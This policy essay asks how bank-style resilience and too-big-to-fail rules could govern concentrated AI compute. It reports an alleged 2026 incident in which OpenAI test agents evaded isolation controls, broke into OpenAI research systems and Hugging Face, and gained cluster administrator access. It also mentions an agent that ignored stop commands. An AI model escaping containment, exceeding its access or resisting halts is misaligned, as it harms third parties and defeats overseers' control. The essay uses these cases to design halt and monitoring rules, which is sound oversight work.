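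A rule that makes one large company smaller can also make another larger, if the second buys what the first sells. Goldman Sachs, itself on the FSB's list, took over the last of GE Capital's American deposits in April 2016.

According to American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*, MetLife won because the council had not shown that the company's insolvency was more than a theoretical possibility. A compute holder could make the same argument, since nobody has documented the capture of a large one. A compute law would be easier to defend in court if it required the regulator to assess how much damage a capture would do, but not to prove that one was likely.

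Prudential's assets rose by 17% while it was designated, and its derivatives business by 37%. The council released it anyway because it concluded that fewer customers would cash in their policies in a crisis than it had assumed in 2013. In *The Last SIFI*, Kress calls the decision illegal, partly because under its own procedures the council was supposed to look for changes at the company or in its markets. By then President Trump's appointees controlled the council, and Kress thinks Prudential had simply waited for them. The council may have been right that its first estimate was too high, but a designated company has little reason to shrink if it expects a friendlier government.

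Three of the four did shrink, which suggests that a costly designation can reduce size. By contrast, LSEG and Google Cloud publicly welcomed their EU designations, Reuters reported. Press statements are weak evidence, but these are consistent with a regime that requires better controls without penalizing growth.

### The expectation of rescue

Lenders who expect a government to rescue a bank will charge it less interest than they charge a smaller rival. Economists call this discount an implicit subsidy. On $500 billion of debt, a discount of 0.2 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year, and the bank can use the money to grow further. After 2008 the G20 countries agreed to reduce the subsidy with extra capital, closer supervision and "resolution", legal procedures for dealing with a failing bank at its investors' expense.

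The FSB's evaluation of these reforms (2021) found that banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits to society. The implicit subsidies had fallen but had not disappeared. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, found that they fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asia. Credit rating agencies also found the resolution rules more credible in Europe and the United States.

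Few large banks had failed in the previous decade, so the FSB's evidence was indirect and came partly from what market prices implied about investors' beliefs. The economist Martin Hellwig objected in *Twelve years after the financial crisis* that serious gaps remained, including how to resolve a bank with essential operations in several countries and who would fund it during the process. The largest banks still had more than 1,000 subsidiaries on average. The FSB's evaluation is therefore fairly good evidence that the reforms made banks safer and investors more cautious, but it does not show that the reforms made the banks less important.

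AI companies have similar reasons to seem indispensable. In a late 2025 interview, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop". Sam Altman, the chief executive, soon backed away from the idea, and the White House ruled out a bailout. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that a developer gains even if no bailout comes, because governments hesitate to withdraw their support and investors feel safer.

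Leicht doubts that a rescue would happen. Governments have usually saved companies that employed many voters, such as carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or that mattered to defence, such as Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs relatively few people, AI is unpopular, and other companies could take over the data centres and chips. Leicht's last point is especially strong for compute holders, whose machines would keep working under a new owner.

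A wider crash would be harder to ignore. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts the planned 2026 investment of five large American technology companies at about $700 billion, some of it financed by debt that pension funds and insurers hold. Chip makers and cloud companies also own stakes in AI developers, so trouble at one could spread to the others. Ramzanali opposes bailouts and suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud. Any relief should come with public benefits, such as a government shareholding.

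An official list could strengthen investors' hopes of rescue, since it identifies companies whose failure the authorities consider dangerous. However, neither the EU nor the UK regime offers suppliers rescue money, and UK suppliers must plan for their own insolvency. It is also mildly encouraging that the implicit subsidy banks got from expected rescues fell in Europe and the United States, although the FSB publicly named systemically important banks every year. The subsidy presumably fell because investors could see how they might lose money.

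Compute would need its own version of resolution. An administrator could keep a bankrupt holder's machines running for essential users while the shareholders took the losses, and then sell the clusters. The supervisor should be able to block any buyer it does not trust with the machines. It should also be wary of letting the largest remaining holder buy everything, since that holder often has the most money and the most suitable staff.

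### Reputation and compliance costs

Banks might also treat designation as a sign of quality. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the policy statement behind the UK rules, calls this the "halo effect". If something goes wrong, a bank employee can more easily defend having chosen a supplier that the central bank examines than one that nobody examines.

The UK regulators restrict what suppliers can say about their designation. A supplier may state that the Treasury has designated it and which services the regulators oversee. It may not imply that the regulators endorse it, or that customers gain any advantage over using a supplier that is not designated, under the FCA's *CTPS 14.1 Referring to oversight by the regulators or Treasury designation*. Banks must also justify their choice of supplier, and designation alone is not a sufficient reason.

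Nine respondents to the consultation doubted that restricting suppliers' advertising would be enough, because the rule would be hard to enforce and banks would still see designated suppliers as safer. They have a point. The list of designated suppliers is public, and if the regime works, those suppliers will become safer. Better oversight would therefore give customers a stronger reason to prefer them.

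Compliance costs could either reduce concentration or entrench it. Prudential put the cost of its designation at $135 million a year, or about 0.02% of its $832 billion in assets. If designation cost every supplier £10 million a year, the cost would be 0.05% of revenue for a cloud company with £20 billion of revenue and 5% for a payments company with £200 million. Among designated suppliers, the burden would therefore be heaviest on the small ones. Seven respondents asked whether suppliers might choose not to offer some services to avoid designation, which would leave that business to larger companies.

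A small undesignated supplier pays none of these costs and could undercut a large designated one. The regulators expected this to offset some of the halo effect, but a cost of 0.05% will barely affect a cloud company's prices. They also thought suppliers were unlikely to withdraw from finance, partly because many of the likely candidates were already preparing for similar rules abroad. They are probably right about Amazon, but less so about a specialist with one product and a small legal department.

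The best reply to the entrenchment argument is that oversight gives customers information they can use to spread their risks. A bank that receives its provider's yearly self-assessment may see weaknesses that persuade it to add a second provider. But the self-assessment does not show how many of the bank's rivals use the same provider. The authorities could publish the share of banks' critical work that each large provider handles for each type of service. Publishing this would let a bank deliberately choose a less popular provider, with little harm to anyone's security.

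### What the first year can show

It is too early to tell whether designation has changed which cloud providers banks use. The first EU list is just over a year old, and the first UK designations are less than five months old. Banks sign multi-year cloud contracts, and GE Capital needed almost three years to get its designation removed.

Market shares do not yet show whether designation reduces concentration. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market at the end of 2023, according to Ramzanali (2025), and 61% in the third quarter of 2026. Designation is unlikely to explain the fall, because the market is worldwide and finance is only one of its many customers. Growth at specialist AI cloud companies is a likelier cause. The share of AI compute owned by the five largest American holders rose over much of the same period, but those figures stop at the end of 2025,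 a few weeks after the EU published its list of designated providers.

The EU's registers of contracts could provide a better test. The authorities could measure how much of banks' critical work each supplier handled before the first list, and again each year afterwards. They could then compare suppliers just above the 10% thresholds with those just below. If banks moved towards suppliers on the list and away from the others, the halo effect would be a likely explanation. With only 19 designated suppliers, a few large contracts could distort the result, so the test would need several years of data.

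### A charge on compute share

Extra capital would not keep an intruder out of a compute holder's machines, so a charge for size would make more sense as a yearly payment. Suppose a holder pays nothing on capacity up to 10% of the world's total, and 5% of the rental value of each unit above that. A holder with 30 of the world's 100 units would pay on 20 of them, which equals the rent on one unit, or 3.3% of the rental value of everything it owns. Unless its size saved it more than that, it would have a reason to sell some of its capacity or buy less.

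Banks can lower their capital surcharge by temporarily adjusting their business at the end of the year, so the Federal Reserve has proposed using yearly averages for some measures. It has also proposed narrower steps between surcharges, so that a small change in a bank's size has a small effect. If compute were measured only at year-end, a holder could similarly lower its total by transferring a cluster to a partner every December.

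A fixed limit would be cruder, because a holder that reached it would have to stop buying chips even if it was the most careful company in the market. As with a freeze on growth, the effect on the defenders would depend on who bought the chips instead.

Splitting up a holder would also have mixed effects on capture. Suppose each company, large or small, has a 1% chance of capture in any year, and that defenders again have 90 units and a hostile actor has 10.

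| | One holder with 30 units | Three holders with 10 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one capture in a year | 1% | 3% |
| Defenders' ratio after one capture | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Average yearly fall in the ratio from 9 to 1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

Splitting the holder makes the worst case much milder but doubles the average loss, because the first few captured units do the most damage to the ratio. Smaller companies might also have weaker security, which would raise the 3% chance of capture. But if a hostile actor needed 25 units to do something catastrophic, it would have to capture two of the smaller holders instead of one large one. The case for splitting is therefore strongest if the main danger comes from hostile actors controlling very large amounts of compute, and weak if a modest amount is dangerous enough.

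Concentrated compute is also more useful for some work. Suppose training a strong defensive model takes 30 units of compute for one month. A defender with 30 units would finish in a month, and the hostile actor, with 10 units in one place, could train a similar model in three. If the law had limited every defender to 5 units, each would need six months, even if together they had nine times as much compute as the hostile actor. They could pool their machines by contract, but they would have to link their sites and trust one another with the model.

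Ramzanali proposes a different split, a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the American law that once separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It would separate the companies that build models from those that own data centres. The separation would prevent a cloud company from favouring its own laboratory. It would not reduce any owner's share of compute, but an owner that had used all its chips itself would have to find customers for them, and a designation test based on customers would then cover it.

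A charge could instead depend on how many machines one set of administrative tools can control, since an intruder who stole the tools could control the same machines. A 30-unit holder could then lower its charge by dividing its machines into three regions with separate log-in systems and staff, while keeping its buildings and customers. For a training run across all three regions, it would have to connect their controls and pay the higher rate until it separated them again.

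## Dangers that resilience rules do not address

Dividing a compute holder's administrative tools limits how many machines an intruder can reach, but machines can also do harm while running as their holder intended. The EU and UK regimes judge a supplier by whether its services keep working, so a compute holder could pass every test while a customer used its chips to hack into hospitals' computer systems.

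The resilience duties on access control, change management and mapping could also help with dangers other than outages, though how much they help depends on who is causing the harm.

| Danger | What the resilience duties do | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Protect the customer's work like anyone else's | None, or slightly harmful |
| Insider | Limit what one person can do alone | Helpful, although emergency access undoes some of it |
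| Company misusing its own compute | Leave the company to run the controls and assess itself | Almost none |
| Government order | Help customers move elsewhere | Helpful to customers, no effect on the order |
| AI system acting against its operators | Restrict its access, but may also restart its work | Mixed |

### Customers, insiders and owners

A customer could rent 10,000 chips, pay on time and use the chips to attack other people's networks. No service would fail, so there would be no outage to report. The holder's maps would show which staff can stop the customer's jobs, but not what the jobs are doing.

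Some resilience duties would protect a malicious customer. If a compute rule copied DORA's contract clauses on transition periods and the return of data without an exception, that customer would get months of extra use and a copy of any model it had trained.

Resilience duties are most useful against insiders. Data centres attract foreign adversaries partly because they depend on control systems that an intruder can manipulate, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. Suppose 200 engineers can each reassign machines anywhere in a holder's network, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of turning against the company. The chance that at least one does so is:

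1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If every such action needs a second engineer's approval, an insider needs an accomplice, and the chance that two or more engineers turn against their employer in the same year is just under 2%. Cutting the number of engineers with this power to 20 would also reduce the chance of a lone insider to 2%. These figures assume that engineers turn independently, which would be wrong if a foreign intelligence service were recruiting them.

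Recovery planning conflicts with restricting access. A holder that must restore a service within 15 minutes at 3 a.m. wants plenty of staff who can act alone, and emergency passwords for when the normal log-in fails. An insider could exploit either. A supervisor who tests only the speed of recovery will push holders towards wider access.

Resilience duties offer little protection when the company itself is the danger. Its managers might train a model without the safeguards they had promised, or use idle chips to spy on a tenant that competes with them. The same people would approve changes and sign the yearly self-assessment. The UK rule that a critical third party must act with integrity would give regulators grounds to act, but it covers only systemic services to finance, and someone would first have to report the misconduct. A compute regime would need inspectors who trace sampled jobs,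 independent reviewers, and a way for staff to contact the supervisor without going through their managers.

### An order to switch off

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, as Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports. It had launched them three days earlier. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the federal government had never before switched off a deployed frontier AI system.

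The shutdown frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies, some of which were hoping to use the models to find and repair software flaws (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Exit planning would have helped these customers, because a company that had tested a second developer's model could have switched to it. The UK regulators already expect suppliers to plan for political problems.

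Resilience duties do not prevent a government from ordering a service to stop, and they probably shouldn't, since a government sometimes has good reasons to do so. But the reasons in this case were disputed. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told the White House that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, PBS reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that several officials thought Amazon's document explaining the problem was misleading, and that OpenAI's best model at the time also had the capabilities it described. Amazon declined to comment on its discussions with the White House. A holder that has practised stopping within minutes can carry out a mistaken order as quickly as a justified one. The authority giving the order should therefore have to state its reasons in writing, and a court should be able to review the order within days.

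### An AI system that gets out of its test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during security tests in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models had regained internet access by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff then began to stop the test runs.

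By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No other public case comes as close to the capture of AI compute, although it involved a small part of one company's machines. OpenAI reports that the events did not affect its customers' data or the functioning and availability of its products. Even if the EU and UK financial regimes had applied to OpenAI, neither would have required a report, because no service to a financial firm had been harmed.

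California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the first alert. On either account, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before that alert.

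Access control and mapping would have helped here. OpenAI has since built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and tightened control over model weights. A resilience supervisor would consider all of these ordinary good practice. Change management is also relevant. The tested models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and a rule could require a named person to approve that reduction.

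Better controls may not be enough if nobody is watching. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. According to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do. Two exercises are limited evidence, but the eleven days in July support the same conclusion.

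### Recovery against shutdown

On 4 July, several days before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' heavy activity knocked an internal OpenAI service offline. Staff opened a security incident, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were misusing the service again. The staff would have done well on a resilience test for the repair, but the people in charge of it did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

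The outcome also depended on luck. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the incident independently. Fortune (2026) reported that they thought Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped existing. They thought this was probably because OpenAI had ended the test runs without realising what the agents were doing. If OpenAI's software had automatically restarted interrupted runs in another data centre, the agents might have carried on.

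The sharpest conflict between the financial model and the needs of AI oversight is that finance sets a target for how quickly a service must recover, while a compute rule would also need a target for how quickly computing must be halted.

| | Recovery-time target | Time-to-halt target |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | The service fails | An authorised person orders a stop |
| Clock stops | The service works again | No copy is running and nothing can restart one |
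| Useful automation | Restarts the work elsewhere | Blocks every restart |
| Main beneficiaries | Customers | People outside the company |
| Cost of a mistake | A harmful workload survives | A useful service stops |

Suppose an agent is misusing 5,000 chips, and the holder's software restarts any interrupted job in another region within five minutes. The holder could add a halt list that every region checks before starting a job.

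| Step | Without a halt list (minutes) | With a halt list (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people confirm the order | 3 | 3 |
| Put the job on the list | – | 2 |
| Stop the machines in the first region | 5 | 5 |
| Find and stop the restarted copy | 25 | 0 |
| Check that no copy is running | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 43 | 20 |

The list more than halves the time to halt, but it would have made little difference in July, when nobody gave an order for eleven days. Finding the agents one day sooner would have saved far more time than any improvement in stopping them. Halt times matter most when monitoring raises the alarm quickly, or when the intruder is likely to do more damage once it notices staff responding. A rule should therefore also set a target for detection, tested with harmless planted jobs.

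### A rule that demands both

A holder can meet both targets if it decides in advance which applies to which work. It would name its main workloads and give each two numbers.

| Workload | After a failure | After an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI models monitoring hospital networks | Restart within 15 minutes | Halt within 15 minutes while a simpler substitute takes over |
| Finished models for ordinary customers | Restart within 4 hours | Halt within 15 minutes |
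| Training run | Restart within 2 hours of the software's return, if a person approves | Halt within 5 minutes and lock away the saved copy |
| Agents that can change the holder's own systems | Restart only if a person approves | Halt within 2 minutes |

Hospital monitoring is the difficult case because the monitoring model might itself have gone wrong. In that case, the hospitals need a substitute that does not depend on the same model, even if it catches fewer intruders. The safest default for any unnamed workload is to keep it off until somebody asks for it.

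The staff also need authority to stop work and practice in using it. Engineers who have never stopped a paying customer's job will hesitate, especially if their contracts and bonuses depend on uptime. A supervisor could order an unannounced halt of a real but unimportant workload twice a year. The holder would pass only if the workload stopped in time and stayed off for a day.

The stop command must not travel through the system it is meant to stop. AI Investigations (2026), a guide for people handling such incidents, mentions an agent that kept deleting data despite repeated stop commands until its operator ended the process at the machine. The guide advises using controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, then looking for scheduled tasks and cloud jobs it may have left running. A compute holder would need a separate network and separate accounts for stopping machines, out of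 reach of the software that assigns jobs. A recovery team would also want a separate path for when the main system is down, but combining the two paths would let anyone who broke into the recovery tools prevent a halt.

The main cost of precautionary halts comes from false alarms. At the rental values used in the earlier discussion of penalties, idling 5,000 chips costs about $15,000 an hour. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, halting for an hour is worthwhile when stopping a real attack an hour sooner would prevent at least $1.5 million of harm. A break-in at another company could easily do that much damage. The calculation would differ for a service that hospitals rely on, which is a reason to set halt rules separately for each workload.

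Companies can bear long pauses in research. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July incident, and that its new safeguards will add an average of 20% to the compute needed for parts of training. OpenAI also paused internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards, according to the Center for AI Safety. These pauses cost OpenAI money but didn't take its products away from customers, whereas the June order cut off Anthropic's users the same day.

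### A second lesson from banking

Banks must also follow anti-money-laundering law, which deals with what their customers do. It requires a bank to verify who its customers are, keep records, watch for suspicious payments and report them to the authorities. Sometimes the bank must refuse to serve a customer. Unlike DORA, which protects a bank's customers from technical failures, anti-money-laundering law protects outsiders from those customers. It applies to both small and large banks, so it doesn't need a list of critical firms.

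*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government borrow this approach. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Under the scheme, a provider would check the identity of any customer whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, keep records, look for fraud and tell the government about customers that matched an official high-risk profile. Providers already bill by chip-hours, which they can convert into operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

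Egan and Heim thought that controlling rented compute would be more precise than controlling chips. A government can't take back an exported chip, but a provider can limit or cut off a customer's access at any time. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because it might cost American companies business and push China to develop its own capacity.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave providers a larger role. They compared compute providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and to banks, which must follow anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers declared, and in some cases enforce the law by cutting off a customer. One of their examples was disabling an AI system that spread like a computer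 worm.

The scheme depends on what a provider can see. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider can probably tell whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it can't tell what data the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A provider could therefore detect an undeclared training run of record size more easily than it could detect a customer using a modest number of chips to break into networks.

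Identity checks also do little when the customer is respectable. OpenAI, which rents most of its compute, would pass any of them, yet its agents attacked another company. Egan and Heim suggested checking that every customer is a real legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent machines for itself. That check would not stop a system from misusing an account somebody else had opened, and access control is the better defence there.

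Both proposals try to cover companies that use their own chips. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their internal use, though they left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues wanted to stop an AI company from avoiding the rules by describing its use as internal. But if a company misuses its own chips, its records are weak protection unless an outsider can check them.

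### What became of the American rules

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report foreign training of highly capable models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No general duty to identify cloud customers appears to have replaced it.

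Another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled some model weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Customer checks survived as conditions on selling chips. A January 2026 rule on licences for exports to China requires the company receiving the chips to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised people from using them remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also give the government a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

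Remote access from other countries was still largely unrestricted. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an American chip could therefore lawfully rent one in, for example, Malaysia.

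The bureau narrowed that opening with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across data centres that work as one.

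That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for roughly 16,000 units:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% of peak speed, 750 chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies room for ordinary business computing but little for frontier training. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

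The rule obliges data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

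The November rule is the strongest customer check that now applies to AI compute, but it mainly checks where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. It would therefore let through an American customer planning a cyber-attack but require a licence for a Chinese company doing harmless research above the threshold. The rule also restricts chip deliveries, so it gives the government no direct way to stop a job that is already running.

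### Privacy and rival companies

Egan and Heim argued that their scheme would not require privacy trade-offs, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. That is a good answer to the objection that providers would have to collect new information, but a weaker one to the objection that they would have to pass it on. A record that a developer has tripled its chip use could reveal an unannounced model, and a foreign customer may not want the US government to have it. Heim and colleagues treat balancing confidentiality and safety as a critical challenge. They also warn that strict rules in one country could push AI work to countries with looser ones.

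The June shutdown is a reason to be cautious about making providers enforcers. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic and also sells its own AI services, and its chief executive took the complaint to the White House. Amazon may well have acted in good faith. But if a law has one company judge another, the company's reports should go to a supervisor, who would check them before anyone lost access, unless the delay would clearly be dangerous.

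To protect privacy, providers could also separate routine records from suspicions, as banks do. A provider would keep usage records itself and hand them over only when a customer crossed the threshold or an investigator had a specific reason to ask. Far fewer people would be under scrutiny than in banking. In the earlier example, Holder A has 40 customers, few enough for a compliance team to know each one, while a large bank has millions.

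Customer records could sometimes protect customers too. Anthropic had to disable its models for everyone because it could not separate foreign nationals from its other users in time. With verified records, it might have kept the service running for some users, though many people would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot.

### Why resilience oversight is still worth having

Resilience oversight offers little protection against a malicious customer or dishonest management. Customer checks cannot replace it, however, because they offer no protection against an insider and not much against an AI system that escapes a test at a well-known company. A supervisor needs the compute holder's maps of its systems to know which accounts an AI agent could reach, and a halt order is effective only if the holder's access controls are sound.

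A supervisor that visits regularly also learns things that an investigator who arrives after the event may miss. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The UK regime's duty of openness and its expert reviews apply without a lawsuit.

Preparing for outages also makes it easier to stop a dangerous system, as with the emergency reserve for hospitals. It helps customers too when someone else decides to stop the system. A security company that had rehearsed switching to another developer's model in case of a technical fault could have made the same switch on the afternoon of 12 June.

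## Which governments could supervise compute holders

Financial regulators could oversee Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they already supervised the banks that bought their cloud services. Most customers for AI compute have no such supervisor. A government would need either another group of customers to work through or a law that applied to compute holders directly.

The United States is in the best position to supervise compute holders, because it hosts most of the world's AI compute and American companies own most of it. Other governments can supervise the data centres on their own territory and set conditions for companies that want to sell there.

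### Working through customers

The United States has had a similar power since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank hires an outside company for work such as bookkeeping, the bank's federal supervisor may examine that work as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must notify the supervisor of the contract within 30 days. Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019.

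The Act is binding, and examiners can look at both continuity and security. But it doesn't create a list of critical suppliers or a resilience standard for them to meet. Its powers to examine suppliers are also clearer than its powers to punish them, so supervisors mostly put pressure on the bank.

American officials could still learn something about AI compute through the Act. An examiner checking a bank's cloud service has good reason to look at the software that assigns machines and the accounts that control it, and the same software and accounts may control the chips that train AI models. The Act gives officials no access to a company like Holder B in the earlier example, which uses all its chips itself.

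The federal government is also a large cloud customer. Companies that host federal AI systems must meet the physical security rules of FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. The American Security Project reports that those rules include measures against malicious insiders. The rules don't cover the 70% to 77% of critical infrastructure operators that are privately owned.

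The AI developer is probably the best candidate for the bank's role, and the EU already uses developers in a similar way. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attacks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI rents most of its machines from companies such as Oracle, so the AI Office could ask OpenAI how Oracle controls access to the machines it supplies. But OpenAI can pass on only what Oracle tells it, and the duty covers only the machines OpenAI's own models use.

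### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and a 2024 presidential memorandum gives each a lead agency. In June 2026 the American Security Project proposed making AI data centres the seventeenth. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a wider AI sector that would also include developers, chip makers and the platforms that deliver models to users. Both want the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to be the lead agency.

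Designation mostly gives companies access to help, and on its own it would oblige a compute holder to do very little. Companies in a designated sector can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free, according to CyberScoop. American Security Project adds that a lead agency can set minimum security requirements, but a memorandum can't give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* therefore asks Congress separately for the power to set security baselines.

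It would also be aimed at outages. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would do debilitating harm to the country. A captured data centre keeps running, so it arguably suffers neither. CISA's conditions for a new sector have the same weakness, because they include debilitating harm from the sector's disruption.

US agencies would probably compete for the job. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop he expected a turf war because the Commerce and Treasury departments have done more to shape AI policy under President Trump. The campaign for a space sector ran into similar trouble.

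ANCHOR-CI, a programme that the Department of Homeland Security started in July, may offer a quicker way. It lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so the director could add Meta without creating a new sector. This is the closest American equivalent to a UK Treasury designation, but the company would get help and meetings instead of duties.

### Congress and the White House

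American politicians have mostly concentrated on AI models and their developers.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act | Developers of models with dangerous capabilities | Access for the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | Bill | Model behaviour |
| Data Center Act | Data centres of 25 megawatts or more | Published figures on power, water and backup supply | Bill | Use of resources, and a little continuity |
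| "Kill switch" bill | AI companies | Shutting down a model on government orders | Bill | Model behaviour |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of very large models | Transparency and outside verification | Revised bill | Model behaviour |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | Bill | Model behaviour |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Federal safety standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft | Model behaviour and the pace of development |
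| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Safety teams, outside auditors, controls and board reviews | Voluntary | Model behaviour |

Senator Mark Warner proposed the first two bills in July 2026. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the Secure AI Act would give the NSA at least 21 days of access to a model, including its weights, but no power to block it. A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale.

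The Data Center Act comes closer to covering compute because its threshold depends on a building's power demand, not its customers. It would therefore apply to Holder B as well as to a cloud company. A 25-megawatt supply is enough for about 22,000 H100-equivalents at the power use of OpenAI's chips in 2025. However, the information collected would be mostly environmental, and the government would have to publish it every year. The published details of backup generation would help anyone planning to cut a site's power, and a compute supervisor would want them kept confidential. King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

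A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This is the closest any of the proposals comes to a time-to-halt rule. But an order to shut down a model would not necessarily let officials isolate a cluster where an intruder was running something else.

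The last three bills in the table all involve a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. Its approval system would put developers in a position similar to that of licensed banks under the financial regimes. The regulator could then approve a model only if the developer trained and ran it on machines with good access controls, and cloud companies would have to improve their controls to keep those developers as customers.

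According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bipartisan SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its research. Officials would need a reliable count of each developer's chips to limit compute, the easiest of those inputs to measure. Most of the Act would take effect after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

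These bills for frontier developers would cover Holder B, assuming it trains large models, but would miss Holder A, which rents its chips to 40 customers, unless it trained models of its own. A captured cluster at Holder A would be just as dangerous as one at Holder B. The financial rules have the opposite gap, since regulators would designate Holder A and miss Holder B.

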